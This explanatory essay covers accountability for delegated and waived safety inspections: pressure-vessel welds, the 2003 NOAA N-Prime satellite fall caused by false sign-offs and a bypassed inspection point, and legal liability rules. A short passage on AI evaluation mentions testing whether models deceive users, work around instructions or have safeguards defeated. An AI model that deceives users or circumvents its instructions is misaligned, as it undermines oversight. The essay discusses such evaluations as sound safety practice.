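# Accountability for delegated and waived safety inspections, in engineering and in AI evaluation

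## What it means to delegate or waive a safety inspection

A safety inspection is an examination of a product, or of the work of making it, to find out whether it meets the requirements that protect people from harm. Pressure vessels, aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear fuel casks all go through many such inspections before use. The duty holder is the party that must ensure and show that the product is safe, whoever inspects it. Duty holders carry out some inspections themselves and delegate others, meaning they assign the inspecting or testing to another party, with or without the power to approve the result.

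ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for this field, distinguishes testing from inspection. Testing determines some characteristic of an object by a fixed procedure, while inspection examines the object and judges whether it conforms to requirements. For example, X-raying a weld is testing, and deciding from the image whether the weld is good enough is inspection. Different firms can do these jobs, so it helps to ask which job a contract covers.

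### Why duty holders delegate

Delegation is normal practice and is not in itself careless. The duty holder often lacks the expertise to do the inspection. A firm that rolls and welds steel plate all year may need an X-ray crew for only a few days. The boiler and pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which many US states write into law, allows for this. An older edition that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes lets a vessel manufacturer use other firms for forming, heat treatment and nondestructive examination (checking for flaws without damaging the part, for instance by X-ray or ultrasound).

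Buyers also delegate inspections for reasons of capacity and cost. A large buyer can't keep staff in every factory that supplies it, so NASA delegates some of the surveillance of its contractors to the Defense Contract Management Agency, a Pentagon body that already oversees defence suppliers and has a separate manual for its NASA work (DCMA, 2025). Some features can only be inspected at the supplier's plant, because the supplier has the only suitable instrument or because a later check would require taking the product apart. The federal purchasing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2002) let buyers accept substantially equivalent inspection methods "to obtain wide competition and low cost", and contracts generally required the contractor to inspect its goods before handing them over.

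Another reason to delegate is that people overlook their own mistakes, and a deadline gives them a reason to. For the storage of spent nuclear fuel, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires in *§ 72.160 Licensee inspection* that someone other than the person who did the work inspect it. NASA (2005) went further in a quality policy that was in force until 2021, which required that the people who provide assurance have no direct responsibility for meeting cost or schedule targets. A company can satisfy both rules with its own employees, but hiring an outside firm is an obvious way to get this independence. A duty holder that let welders approve their own welds would be in a weaker position than one that delegated the inspection.

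A duty holder that uses an outside inspector for these reasons needs that inspector to be qualified and independent. Qualification means demonstrated competence to carry out a particular inspection, as distinct from general experience. Twenty years of welding, for example, does not teach someone to read an X-ray film. Independence means that the inspected party does not control the inspector's pay, selection, access, findings or future work. ISO/IEC defines it as freedom from another's "control or authority", without specifying where the control might come from.

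### One weld, from the subcontractor to the regulator

Suppose a chemical plant orders a steel pressure vessel too large to ship in one piece. A subcontractor makes the shell sections in its shop and welds a nozzle, a short pipe connection, into one of them. The prime contractor assembles the sections at the plant. The plant is the customer, and the regulator is the state where the vessel will be installed, because a vessel in the United States must comply with that state's boiler and pressure vessel law. National Board (2026), a guide from the association of chief boiler inspectors in the United States and Canada, covers this legal requirement and much of what reviewers look for in a manufacturer's quality system.

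Checks on the nozzle weld begin before any welding. The manufacturer examines the steel plate when it arrives. The Authorized Inspector, an outside official required by the code, then compares the mill's test report or a certificate of compliance with the specification, as described in the National Board's *Inspection of Materials*. So the Inspector accepts the steel partly on the basis of measurements that someone else took. Reviewers also check whether the manufacturer's quality system recognises the Inspector's right to call for, and watch, a test of the welding procedure or of any welder's ability.

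Several parties may inspect the finished weld. The welder and the subcontractor's quality department both check it, and a hired radiography firm X-rays it. The prime contractor can send someone to the shop, and the customer can send a source inspector, who inspects at the supplier's plant. When the customer is the US government, source inspection at a subcontractor's plant does not relieve the prime contractor of any of its obligations under the contract.

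The subcontractor then stamps the section and supplies a partial data report, a signed form that covers its share of the work. At the site, the prime contractor completes the assembly, does the remaining examinations and the final pressure test, fills in the main data report and stamps the vessel. The Authorized Inspector must make every inspection that the code specifies, monitor the manufacturer's own examinations, and verify that the design calculations are on file when the manufacturer signs. The boiler section of the code, also from the Wisconsin Legislature, requires the inspector to have passed a written examination and to work for the inspection service of a state, a city or a Canadian province, or for an insurer that covers boilers.

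The plant, as the customer, also has duties. It sets the design requirements, such as how much metal to allow for corrosion, and it can agree with the manufacturer on more examination than the code demands. It must also ensure that the pressure relief devices are properly in place before the vessel first runs. The plant is therefore the duty holder for part of the vessel's safety and a customer for the rest.

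### Doing, approving, overseeing and answering

Four jobs run through this story, and everyday speech uses "responsible for the inspection" for all of them.

The radiography firm, or whoever else examines the weld with an instrument or by eye, does the inspection. Approving the result is a separate act. ISO/IEC splits approval into a review of whether the evidence suffices, a decision, and an attestation, which is the formal statement that the product meets the requirements. In the vessel's case, the manufacturer first determines that the weld complies, and the vessel may be stamped only after the Authorized Inspector accepts the work.

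Overseeing the inspector means making sure that the inspector is competent, free from pressure and truthful. The Authorized Inspector's employer does this under an ASME accreditation. For that accreditation, its management must commit to using inspectors who hold valid commissions and have no conflict of interest, according to the checklist in ASME (2026). The manufacturer is responsible for overseeing the radiography firm. It can do so with a back-check, in which another party repeats some of the inspections to test whether the first inspector reported truthfully. For example, the manufacturer might pick one weld in twenty, have a second crew X-ray it, and compare the films.

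A party that delegates an inspection remains responsible for the outcome. Under the code, whoever completes and signs the main data report "assumes full Code responsibility for the vessel", and the manufacturer must make sure that work done by others also complies. The prime contractor in the example is still responsible for the nozzle weld, even though others made it, X-rayed it and gave the final acceptance, and the contractor does not supervise the person who accepted it. Similarly, eCFR's *§ 72.142 Quality assurance organization* lets a US nuclear licensee delegate the work of its quality programme to contractors, but the licensee remains responsible for the programme.

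In practice, people can lose track of who is supposed to do what, so that nobody in the shop thinks of the person who is formally responsible. An article by the National Board gives a real example. The code requires the Authorized Inspector to check the vessel for dimensional defects. Yet when inspectors gave their views on their most important inspections, none of them included checking the vessel's dimensions against the drawings, and the article describes "confusion and lack of uniformity" on the subject. If a nozzle were a few centimetres out of place, the manufacturer could count on the Inspector to catch it while the Inspector assumed it was the manufacturer's job, and the vessel would ship with the defect.

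Loose vocabulary makes this worse, because "inspected" on a form could mean either that a person X-rayed the weld or that a person confirmed that the X-ray crew used a sound method. A committee that wrote to the US nuclear regulator in NRC (1976) wanted to separate clearly the "examiner", who conducts the test, from the "inspector", who is responsible for things like whether the test method is valid.

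It helps to treat delegation as something the other side has to accept. DCMA has procedures for accepting or declining a letter of delegation from NASA, and for what to do when NASA withdraws one, so NASA doesn't have to assume that someone has agreed to watch a contractor. It also helps to ask for more than a statement of who is responsible. NRC's *Checklist for Evaluating Acceptance of Quality Assurance Elements* requires an applicant to both retain and exercise responsibility for quality, and an applicant that delegates major portions of the programme must describe how it exercises that responsibility. Exercising responsibility seems a better test than retaining it, because a company can retain responsibility without doing anything.

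### First, second and third parties

Inspectors also differ in their relationship to the maker and the customer. First-party inspection is done by the maker, second-party inspection by the customer, and third-party inspection by a body separate from both. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, an external body that acts for the maker and under the maker's control is still doing first-party work. The hired radiography firm would normally count as a first-party inspector, even though it has its own name and premises.

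Whether an inspection is first-, second- or third-party depends on the inspector's relationship to the maker and the buyer, so the same firm can X-ray one vessel for its maker (first-party) and another for its buyer (second-party). DCMA's work for NASA is second-party because NASA is the buyer. ISO/IEC also counts regulators as second parties when they enforce product laws on behalf of consumers, because it considers them to represent the users' interest. In the weld example, the Authorized Inspector comes closest to a third party. A company's statement that it "used an outside firm" doesn't show which kind of inspection took place.

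### Mandatory inspection points

The timing of a weld inspection matters because the welder lays down metal in several passes, and the later ones cover the first, called the root. NASA's policy describes such work as having quality characteristics "not wholly visible in the end item", so an inspector can establish conformity only by checking the work step by step.

A mandatory inspection point is a step in a procedure at which a named inspector must be present, or must approve, before work continues. The NRC calls it a hold point. The licensee's representative witnesses or inspects the step, work should not proceed without that person's consent, and the job documents must show where the hold points are. If nobody can inspect the product directly, the same NRC rule requires monitoring of the process, equipment and workers instead. NASA requires its own officials to identify a product's safety-critical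 attributes and the inspection points at which the government itself must take part.

On the nozzle weld, the customer might insist that its representative see the root pass before the welder covers it. If the representative is two hours late, the crew stands idle for two hours. Most of the pressure to skip inspections probably comes from small delays like this one, where the cost of waiting is known and a flaw is very unlikely.

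### Waivers, bypasses and false sign-offs

A waiver is a decision by someone with authority that a product may go ahead without undergoing or passing a required check. Who has that authority depends on the stakes. In US military purchasing, *Subpart 246.4* allows only the head of the organisation that controls the design to accept defective critical safety items for aircraft and ships, though the head may delegate this power when the defect is minor. The decision therefore rests with the people who understand what the part has to withstand.

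A waiver differs from an exemption written into the rules, which applies without anyone making a decision about the individual case. Under the edition of the code that Wisconsin publishes, a vessel doesn't need an Authorized Inspector if its volume is no more than 5 cubic feet at a design pressure of 250 psi, 3 cubic feet at 350 psi, or 1½ cubic feet at 600 psi. It must still meet every other requirement, and it can't have a quick-opening closure or be of a type that needs full radiography. A later owner can tell from the vessel's "UM" mark that it was made under this exemption.

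A bypass is skipping a required check without permission, as when the crew in the example covers the root pass because the representative hasn't come. A false sign-off is a record that somebody did or witnessed a check when nobody did. This would happen if the representative arrived at four o'clock, found the weld finished, trusted the crew and signed the line for the root pass. Bypasses and false sign-offs often occur together, as they did before the NOAA N-Prime weather satellite fell to a factory floor in 2003.

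These events leave different traces in the weld's file.

| What happened at the root pass | What the file holds a year later |
|---|---|
| The representative inspected it | A signature and a date at the right step |
| Someone with authority waived the inspection | No inspection signature, but a signed decision with a reason and a scope |
| The crew bypassed it | A blank line, with no decision to explain it |
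| The representative signed falsely | A signature and a date at the right step |

The first and last rows are identical, which is why a false sign-off does more damage than an honest gap. The next reader of the file will ask about a blank line, but will wrongly take a false signature to mean that the inspection was done. Detecting a false sign-off takes evidence from outside the form, such as a gate log showing that the representative was elsewhere that morning, or a back-check while the feature is still open to inspection. Good records also leave room for a partly complete check. *PGI 246.4* provides a circular stamp for material that a US military inspector has examined against some of the contract's requirements, with further inspection still to come, so the inspector doesn't have to either leave the record blank or overstate what was checked.

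### The same terms in AI evaluation

Companies that develop AI models run comparable checks, called evaluations, before they release a model. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, in order to judge its risks. Developers typically test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, whether it deceives its users or works around its instructions, and how well its safeguards hold up when people try to defeat them. The machines, network and software in which the testers operate the model are called the evaluation environment. An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's safety case, which is the argument and evidence that the model is safe enough to use. The results usually reach the public in a system card, where the developer describes the model, the tests and the safeguards.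 Because the developer writes it, a system card is a first-party statement even where it reports an outside evaluator's findings. An evaluator that works under the developer's control is also doing first-party work by ISO/IEC's definition, like the radiography firm.

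## How checks were signed off and waived before the NOAA N-Prime accident

NOAA N-Prime was a weather satellite that Lockheed Martin was building at its plant in Sunnyvale, California. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) funded it and would operate it, while NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center managed the contract. On Saturday 6 September 2003, a crew was tilting the satellite onto its side when it slid off its cart and fell about three feet to the floor. Nobody was hurt, but the fall badly damaged the satellite, on which NASA had spent an estimated $223 million.

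The satellite fell because 24 bolts were missing from the cart, and none of the several people responsible for checking found this out beforehand. NASA's *NOAA N-PRIME Mishap Investigation* (2004) draws on interviews with everyone present and reconstructs the morning from paperwork and door records. Four of the investigation board's five regular members were NASA officials from outside Goddard and the fifth was an Air Force colonel, so NASA was largely investigating itself. The board still faulted the government's oversight as well as Lockheed's crew.

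### How the bolts went missing

That Saturday the crew had to put shims (thin spacers) under one of the satellite's instruments, which meant laying the satellite on its side. They used a turnover cart, which holds a satellite upright and then slowly tilts it. The satellite sits on an adapter plate, and the 24 bolts hold that plate to the cart.

Lockheed built military weather satellites in the next hall, and the two programmes shared equipment. On 27 August the military programme's technicians began converting the N-Prime team's cart because their own was out of service. They took out the 24 bolts that held the adapter plate to the cart. Then they found that this cart also had a fault, decided that their own would be easier to fix, and stopped, leaving the plate on the cart unbolted.

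Nobody tagged the cart as half-converted or told the N-Prime team, and Lockheed's rules didn't require anyone to. Company policy required each user to verify shared equipment before each use, whatever the last user had done. That policy is defensible, but it left a single check to prevent a satellite from being put on a half-dismantled cart.

The people who had to make that check were working at short notice. Lockheed had planned the job for the following Wednesday, but moved it up to Saturday when a problem with a sister satellite left that day free. The first call for technicians went out on Thursday. In the rush, the test engineer asked technicians to work on the satellite without approved paperwork. His usual lead technician quarrelled with him about it and stayed away on Saturday. The test engineer had been through eight cart set-ups, but had always relied on the lead technician to check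 the cart.

The crew also worked from a procedure with handwritten changes, known as redlines. Four of the redlined steps broke Lockheed's rules on redlines, but the test engineer and a quality engineer approved them. The crew had to jump between parts of the document, which nobody had used in that form before. NASA's *Procedure Devolvement over Time in a Seriesed Spacecraft Program* (2012) describes another handling mishap on the same satellite that also followed changes to a procedure. The procedure originally called for a bolt and nut to secure a folding antenna, but successive changes let crews use a cord instead. The cord broke while a crew was rotating the satellite, and the antenna swung out and damaged part of an instrument.

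The crew was experienced, with about 290 satellite lifts between its members. Nearly all of them told NASA's board that this was just another routine operation. The board thought this familiarity had made them less attentive.

The board pieced together the following timeline. Some of the times are estimates.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:07–6:13 | The test engineer and the first of the crew enter the hall |
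| About 6:30 | The crew phones Lockheed's product assurance inspector and the government's quality representative |
| 6:42 | The inspector arrives and stamps the step that covers the cart |
| 6:45–7:06 | The crew lifts the satellite onto the cart and bolts it to the adapter plate |
| 7:06–7:16 | The crew turns the satellite about its vertical axis |
| 7:28 | The satellite slides off at 13 degrees of tilt |
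| 8:25 | The government's quality representative arrives |

### Three signatures for a check that nobody made

Before the lift, the procedure required the crew to "assure" the cart's configuration, and three people had to sign for it. The lead technician stamped the procedure to confirm that he had performed every step. The test engineer signed to confirm that the steps were done and that he had witnessed any tightening of bolts to a set force. The product assurance inspector, from Lockheed's quality department, signed to confirm that the steps had been completed successfully.

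The test engineer in charge of the operation checked the cart's condition by reading paperwork from an earlier operation, which described the cart before the military programme removed the bolts. NASA's board concluded that if he had physically checked the cart, he would have found the loose plate and the accident would not have happened.

The board wasn't entirely consistent about how clear his instructions were. It called his decision contrary to standard procedure and to his training, but it also found that the procedure did not explain how to "assure" the configuration or specify a visual inspection. Both findings can be true if the crews had learned the right method on the job and nobody had written it down. But someone told only to "assure" the configuration could review old paperwork and sign in good faith.

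A substitute filled in for the lead technician that morning. He prepared the cart and stamped the step without checking the bolts himself. According to the board, he had confidence in the test engineer.

The product assurance inspector had even less information. Nobody had told him about the job in advance, and he was on his way to another programme when the crew phoned. By the time he entered the hall at 6:42, the technicians had finished the steps he was supposed to witness. He could have delayed the lift to check the cart, but he stamped the procedure because he knew and trusted the crew. The lift began about three minutes later.

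Lockheed's rules let an inspector verify a step afterwards if that was still possible, so this inspector's lateness was not the real problem. At 6:42 he could still have checked the bolts, because the satellite was not yet on the cart and the bolt heads normally stick up above the plate. A short walk around the cart would probably have been enough to check them.

The file had signatures from three people with different duties. But the engineer had relied on out-of-date paperwork, the technician had relied on the engineer, and the inspector had relied on them both, so a fourth signature of the same kind would not have helped.

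NASA's board classed the technician's and the inspector's false sign-offs as "routine violations", a term from a method for analysing human error in aviation accidents. It means habitual rule-breaking that people in authority tolerate. The board classed the test engineer's reliance on paperwork as an error of judgement. The board also found that Lockheed's quality supervisors regularly let inspectors sign for work after the fact. The two men who signed that morning were doing what their workplace normally accepted. That doesn't excuse them, but it suggests that replacing them would have changed little.

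### The remark about empty bolt holes

The crew had more chances to notice the missing bolts after the signatures. Technicians wiped the adapter plate with alcohol, including the places where the bolt heads should have been. They then worked within inches of the empty holes as they bolted the satellite down. Some of them remarked that the operation had never gone so smoothly, without realising that the missing bolts were the reason. Friction from the satellite's weight held the plate in place even when they turned the satellite on its vertical axis.

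The technician supervisor, who was filling in for a missing technician, commented that there were empty bolt holes. Several technicians overheard him, but the test engineer dismissed the comment and the crew continued working.

The engineer probably misunderstood which empty holes the supervisor meant. The joint between the satellite and the adapter plate has 88 holes, and crews normally fill only every other one for work on the ground, where the loads are small. NASA's board thought the supervisor may have been looking at the 24 holes that should have held bolts, while the engineer took him to mean the 44 that were supposed to be empty. The supervisor had never set up a turnover cart himself, so he couldn't tell that anything was wrong and didn't press the point.

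Someone could have walked over and looked in a minute, but staff told the board that they were very reluctant to hold up an operation unless they were absolutely sure of a problem, and that an uncomfortable feeling was not an acceptable reason to speak up. Lockheed had an error-prevention programme, and each crew member carried a card listing things to think about before starting work. The test engineer was also supposed to brief the whole crew on safety, but the board found no good evidence that he did.

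*Flight Systems Integration & Test* (Wright, 2018), a NASA engineer's review of accidents in spacecraft assembly, used N-Prime as an example of poor communication and argued that any team member should be able to halt an unsafe operation. Wright contrasted it with the preparation of the Magellan probe for its 1989 launch to Venus. A technician had doubts about how a crew had connected the lines that would ignite a rocket motor, so he checked and found them attached to the wrong ports. He didn't have to be certain that something was wrong before he checked, whereas the people at Sunnyvale felt that they did.

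### The safety representative whom nobody called

The procedure required a safety engineer, or someone the safety engineer designated, to be present. Lockheed's usual safety engineer was away supporting a launch. The company had named an alternate, but nobody contacted either of them. Someone wrote in the margin of the procedure that the crew had not notified safety staff, and the work continued.

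This was a bypass of the safety presence, since nobody with authority had approved it, though the board described it as routine "waiving". The margin note was an honest record, unlike the stamps for the cart, but it had no effect because no supervisor questioned it. Supervisors had not questioned earlier absences of safety staff either.

NASA's board was unsure whether a safety representative would have prevented the fall. The safety staff at Sunnyvale mostly reviewed procedures and prepared for launches, and they rarely watched a lift unless it was unusual. The board also found that nobody had ever done a hazard analysis of operations inside the plant, so a safety engineer who attended might have had no particular reason to look at the bolts.

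### The government's mandatory inspection point

The government had its own check on the operation, a mandatory inspection point that required a government representative to be present whenever anyone moved the satellite. NASA had delegated this work to DCMA, the Pentagon's contract management agency. DCMA was short of staff, and Goddard's system assurance manager had agreed in an informal e-mail exchange that it did not have to cover weekends. NASA's own quality representative at the plant was to cover them instead.

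NASA, DCMA and Lockheed all assumed that the quality representative had the authority to act for DCMA, but it is less clear that anyone explained the job to him. When the crew phoned him at home at about 6:30, he told them to proceed and said he would be in as soon as he could, and he arrived almost an hour after the satellite fell.

NASA's board wrote that he "inappropriately waived a Mandatory Inspection Point", but also concluded that he did not know about it. He seems to have thought he was needed for the work on the instrument later in the morning, not for the lift. If so, he never weighed the risk of letting the lift go ahead without him, and it was a waiver only in the sense that the crew asked the right person and he agreed.

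The board cautioned that his presence "may not have prevented the mishap", and the details support this. The inspection point covered movement of the satellite, and no rule required the government to witness the preparation of the cart. He had watched 20 to 25 turnovers at the plant but had never seen anyone fit the adapter plate and its bolts. Three people had already signed for the cart, and if he had come in on time, he might well have watched the crew lower the satellite onto it without stopping them.

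The waiver matters instead because the board took it as evidence of a failed barrier. An inspection point is useful only if work stops there. Here the crew got past it with one phone call to a man at home, who had taken over the duty through an e-mail agreement and apparently didn't know what it covered. The same call would have worked on a day when a government inspector could have caught the fault. Waiting for him would have delayed the start of the lift by about an hour and forty minutes.

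### Why nobody above the shop floor stepped in

DCMA documented skipped checks at Sunnyvale. When it finds that a contractor has broken a requirement, it writes a corrective action request, a formal demand to fix the problem. NASA's board reviewed the requests DCMA wrote between April 2001 and September 2003 and found repeated violations, including inspectors stamping work improperly and crews bypassing mandatory inspection points. NASA treated the detailed analysis as proprietary and left it out of the published report, so the public doesn't know how many of these requests there were.

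During the same period, DCMA's technical audits, annual safety audits and summaries of the corrective action requests all described a healthy plant with no noteworthy problems.

The board did not fully explain how the same agency could produce both sets of documents, but its findings on how problem reports were handled suggest an answer. NASA and Lockheed tracked how promptly Lockheed closed its own reports of defects and errors. Nobody sorted those reports by cause or had an effective way to confirm that DCMA's requests had led to a lasting fix. Suppose that ten times in a year an inspector stamped work he had not seen, and each time Lockheed reminded him of the rule and closed the report within a week. Lockheed would have a perfect record for promptness, even though all ten reports had the same cause.

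The quality representative had some of the missing information. He knew about problems with procedures and safety oversight, but he tended to resolve them directly with Lockheed and did not report them to the NASA project. This may have fixed individual problems quickly, but it left his employer unaware that they kept happening.

NASA had three resident representatives at the plant, one for quality and two for integration and testing. All three were former Lockheed employees whom Goddard had hired as outside contractors, and no civil servant from the project worked on site. The quality representative had been Lockheed's product assurance manager at the same plant, so he was overseeing the department he used to run. The board acknowledged that all three were technically well qualified and that knowing the staff could help to solve problems. But it worried that they would place too much confidence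 in former colleagues, and thought this probably influenced the quality representative's judgement. Someone with no ties to Lockheed might still have answered the phone call the same way if given the same poor briefing, and the board couldn't show otherwise.

Cutbacks further weakened oversight. The two satellites then at Sunnyvale were the last of a line that had been flying since 1978, and both Lockheed and the government were reducing spending and staff as the work ran out. Lockheed's civilian and military programmes shared three quality inspectors, and Goddard's assurance manager had recently taken on a second project. Goddard's quality staff resolved problems that others brought to them but seldom reviewed procedures or made unannounced inspections.

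Goddard had also encouraged Lockheed to shift people and dates between the two satellites to save time. NASA's board believed these trade-offs may have unintentionally rewarded Lockheed for taking risks such as the Saturday operation.

### Who paid

The 2004 repair estimate was $135 million. According to the Space.com article *Lockheed Martin Profits To Pay for NOAA N-Prime Repairs*, Lockheed agreed to contribute all the profit it had earned on the satellite and to finish the work at cost. The government would pay the rest. Neither side disclosed the amount of the profit.

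The accounts of Lockheed Martin (2003) give a rough idea of how the bill was split. In the quarter of the accident, the company took a $30 million charge to reverse the profits it had recorded so far on a NASA satellite programme, after what it called "a handling incident". If Lockheed handed back about that much, the government's share would have been about $100 million, less any future profit that the two sides counted towards the bill. The charge was modest for Lockheed, whose space division still increased its operating profit by 34% that quarter, to $95 million.

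The form of the contract probably explains much of this split. The contract was cost-plus-award-fee, which means the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee that depends on performance. The contractor therefore mostly risks the fee, and sometimes it receives the fee anyway. On a later NOAA satellite programme, GOES-R, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General questioned $10.3 million in award fees that the government had paid to a contractor because estimates of the damage to the spacecraft and its instruments came late.

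At least part of the government's share of the bill probably fell on NOAA, because it reimbursed NASA for the satellite programme, rather than on the officials who had let the inspections lapse. NOAA had the least say of any agency in how the work was inspected, and its liaison staff had no direct oversight of NASA's contractors.

Lockheed kept the job of rebuilding the satellite, and a NASA spokesman said he did not expect the accident to affect the company's future bids. A company spokesman said in Satellite Today's *NASA* that Lockheed's own investigators blamed workers who had not followed written procedures. Their explanation matches the NASA board's account of the immediate cause but leaves out most of what the board found about supervisors, staffing and the government. The company spokesman also said Lockheed had made the changes both investigations recommended, and that audits by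 its customer had confirmed the correction.

### What the board recommended

Several of the NASA board's recommendations dealt with signatures. The board wanted both Lockheed and the government to ban anyone from signing for an operation without personal knowledge of it. It told Lockheed to define words such as "assure" and "verify" in its procedures, to stop writing new procedures as redlines, and to have someone other than the crew or its witnesses review each redline. It also recommended closed-circuit cameras in the assembly area, which could help expose false sign-offs.

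In response to the problems with the cart, the board called for central records of the condition and repair of shared equipment. It also asked Lockheed and the government to look for patterns in their problem reports, and asked DCMA to find out why its audits had missed the trend.

The board recommended that a full-time government representative lead the contract staff at the plant. This would be a civil servant from either the project or DCMA, preferably at a higher grade than NASA then authorised. The board also recommended that NASA rewrite the letters setting out the duties of DCMA and the resident representatives, and fund DCMA well enough to carry out its duties. After the report came out, NASA said it was increasing its oversight of Lockheed's work at Sunnyvale.

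The board wanted Lockheed to get the project office's approval before waiving a sign-off by quality, safety or government staff. Any waiver of a government inspection would need the consent of Goddard's system assurance manager. Under these rules, the quality representative could not have approved the lift from home on his own authority. The decision would have gone to the project office, which had agreed by e-mail to release DCMA from weekend work.

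## Who stays answerable in law when an inspection is delegated

After the NOAA N-Prime accident, Lockheed and the government settled the costs between themselves. Nobody was hurt, so no injured person had a claim. Other failed inspections involve more parties, and who is answerable can then depend on who is asking. A regulator wants to know whom it can sanction, a customer who must redo the work, and an injured person whom to sue. Different legal rules apply to each, so a duty holder that has delegated an inspection may not be answerable to one of these parties but still be answerable to the others.

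### Nuclear regulation: retained responsibility

US nuclear regulation has the clearest rule. A company that wants to build or run a nuclear plant needs a quality assurance programme, which covers the planned checks on everything that affects safety. Criterion I of Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear rules (reproduced by CustomsMobile) makes the applicant responsible for setting up and carrying out this programme. The applicant may delegate all or part of the work to contractors, agents or consultants, "but shall retain responsibility for the quality assurance program".

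The permission to delegate is wide. A utility could hire one firm to write its procedures, another to X-ray its welds and another to audit them both, but it would still answer to the regulator for a contractor's failure. That responsibility continues after the utility gets its licence. According to a footnote in Chan Robles' copy of *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50*, the word "applicant" also covers companies that already hold a licence.

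The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 71.103 Quality assurance organization* applies the same rule to the packaging and transport of radioactive material. The corresponding eCFR rule for spent-fuel storage also requires the licensee to set out people's authority and duties in writing. Such a document could have helped N-Prime's quality representative.

Suppose a utility hires a radiography firm, and a technician who is behind schedule submits the same good film under ten different weld numbers. Under Criterion I, the NRC can treat the ten unexamined welds as a failure of the utility's programme, even though the technician deceived the utility too. This is defensible because the utility chose the firm, agreed the schedule and could have ordered a back-check. The utility may be able to recover its costs from the firm under their contract, but that doesn't affect what it owes the regulator.

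Criterion I is a rule about the regulator and the company it regulates. It doesn't determine who would compensate a neighbour injured by the plant, or whether a customer who also inspected the welds should share the cost of repairing them.

### Government contracts: the customer's inspector misses a defect

In US government contracts, the contractor usually remains answerable for its work even if the government's own inspector watched it being done and didn't object.

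ConstructionRisk's *No Equitable Relief for Contractor that Failed to Comply with Specifications* (2020) describes a failed appeal by Watts Constructors. Watts had a contract to build a facility for the US Army, and the specifications required conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wiring. Helix, which installed the wiring, did not comply with that requirement. Quality assurance inspectors from the Army Corps of Engineers saw the work and did not object. Late in the job, a more senior inspector who knew the conduit requirements better noticed the problem, and the government required Watts to remove and replace the cable.

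The contractor's side argued that the government had waived the requirement. It also argued estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a position that another party has relied on. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between the US military and its contractors, rejected both arguments. It agreed that it would have been "far better" if the first inspectors had recognised the error and stopped the work, but their inaction did not change the meaning of the contract or amount to a waiver.

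The law firm Cohen Seglias explains the principle behind such rulings: government inspectors are there for the government's benefit, not the contractor's. If the contract makes the contractor responsible for compliance, the contractor stays responsible whether or not an inspector is present. Under the opposite rule, a customer would take on some of the risk of every defect its inspectors missed, so its safest course would be to send no inspectors.

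Contracts often state that the contractor remains responsible after a review of paperwork, as well as after a site visit. One contract that came before the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals provided that the government's review or approval of the design did not relieve the contractor of responsibility for errors in it.

The contractor's position improves once the government formally accepts the finished work. According to Cohen Seglias, acceptance is final unless the government proves latent defects, fraud, or gross mistakes that amount to fraud. A latent defect is one that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed. If an inspector misses an obvious defect during construction, the government can therefore still reject the work, but it may lose that right once it accepts the building. If the Army had accepted the Watts building with the missing conduit in plain view, Watts would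 have had a much better case. A contractor that used a false sign-off to get its work accepted would probably not have this protection, because of the exception for fraud.

The government can also knowingly accept defective work. Under a standard clause in another Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals case, the contractor must correct non-conforming work at its own expense unless the government, in the public interest, consents to accept it at an adjusted price. That consent is a true waiver because the government decides to accept the work, whereas the inspectors in the Watts case only failed to object.

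A customer can still lose money by failing to catch a contractor's error. EJCDC's *Contractor's Entitlement to Additional Compensation for Remedying Defects*, a commentary from a group that publishes standard construction contracts, describes the appeal of Buck Town Contractors, which made an error early in building a levee for the Corps of Engineers. The same appeals board ruled that the Corps could and should have caught the error and had it corrected before authorising the company to build the levee up, so it would be unfair for Buck Town to bear all the cost of reconstruction. The board held that the contracting officer ought to have known of the error, even if he did not. It left the two sides to negotiate the amount.

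The two rulings are compatible if liability depends on what the customer did next. The inspectors in the Watts case stayed silent, whereas the Corps authorised Buck Town to carry on and put more earth on top of the mistake. On that reading, a customer that releases work at a mandatory inspection point takes on more risk than one whose inspector is only present on site. Even then, the contractor still bears some responsibility, and EJCDC's standard contract keeps the contractor primarily responsible for compliance.

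### Injured people and non-delegable duties

An injured person who never signed a contract usually has to rely on tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, rather than contract law. By default, English tort law makes an organisation liable for its own carelessness and that of its employees, but not for that of an independent contractor. A company that takes care to choose a competent inspection firm is therefore not normally liable if the firm makes a mistake.

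A non-delegable duty is an exception to this. The organisation must take care itself and also ensure that whoever does the work takes care. The name is a little misleading, because the organisation may delegate the work but not the legal duty. In an 1883 case about a builder who damaged a neighbour's house, Lord Blackburn explained that the owner who hired the builder could get the builder to promise reimbursement but remained liable to the neighbour.

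The leading modern English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson at a public pool and suffered a serious brain injury. She alleged that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent. The council responsible for her school had hired a business, Direct Swimming Services, to provide the lessons. That business supplied both the teacher and the lifeguard, and the council employed neither.

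The lower courts threw out the claim that the council had a non-delegable duty, and the Supreme Court restored it. The Supreme Court decided that the council had breached its own duty if carelessness by the teacher or lifeguard had injured the girl. It ruled before any trial, so it did not find that anyone had been careless.

Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, set aside older cases about hazardous work and found five features in the rest:

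- The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant for protection, as children, patients and prisoners are.
- The claimant was already in the defendant's custody or care, in a relationship that implies a positive duty to protect the claimant from harm.
- The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the job itself or uses someone else.
- The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of its duty, along with the control over the claimant that goes with it.
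- The contractor was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

His reasons were mostly about fairness. The law requires parents to entrust their children to a school, and they generally know nothing about the contractors it uses. Until fairly recently, schools' own staff did most of this work, and the authority was liable for their mistakes. Fee-paying schools already had the same responsibility under their contracts with parents.

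Lady Hale, who agreed with him, imagined three girls injured in similarly careless swimming lessons. One goes to a private school, another to a state school that employs its own swimming teachers, and the third to a state school that uses a contractor. Without a non-delegable duty, only the third girl would be unable to sue her school, and Lady Hale thought an ordinary person would find that baffling. She wrote that a school or hospital did not discharge its responsibility "simply by choosing apparently competent people".

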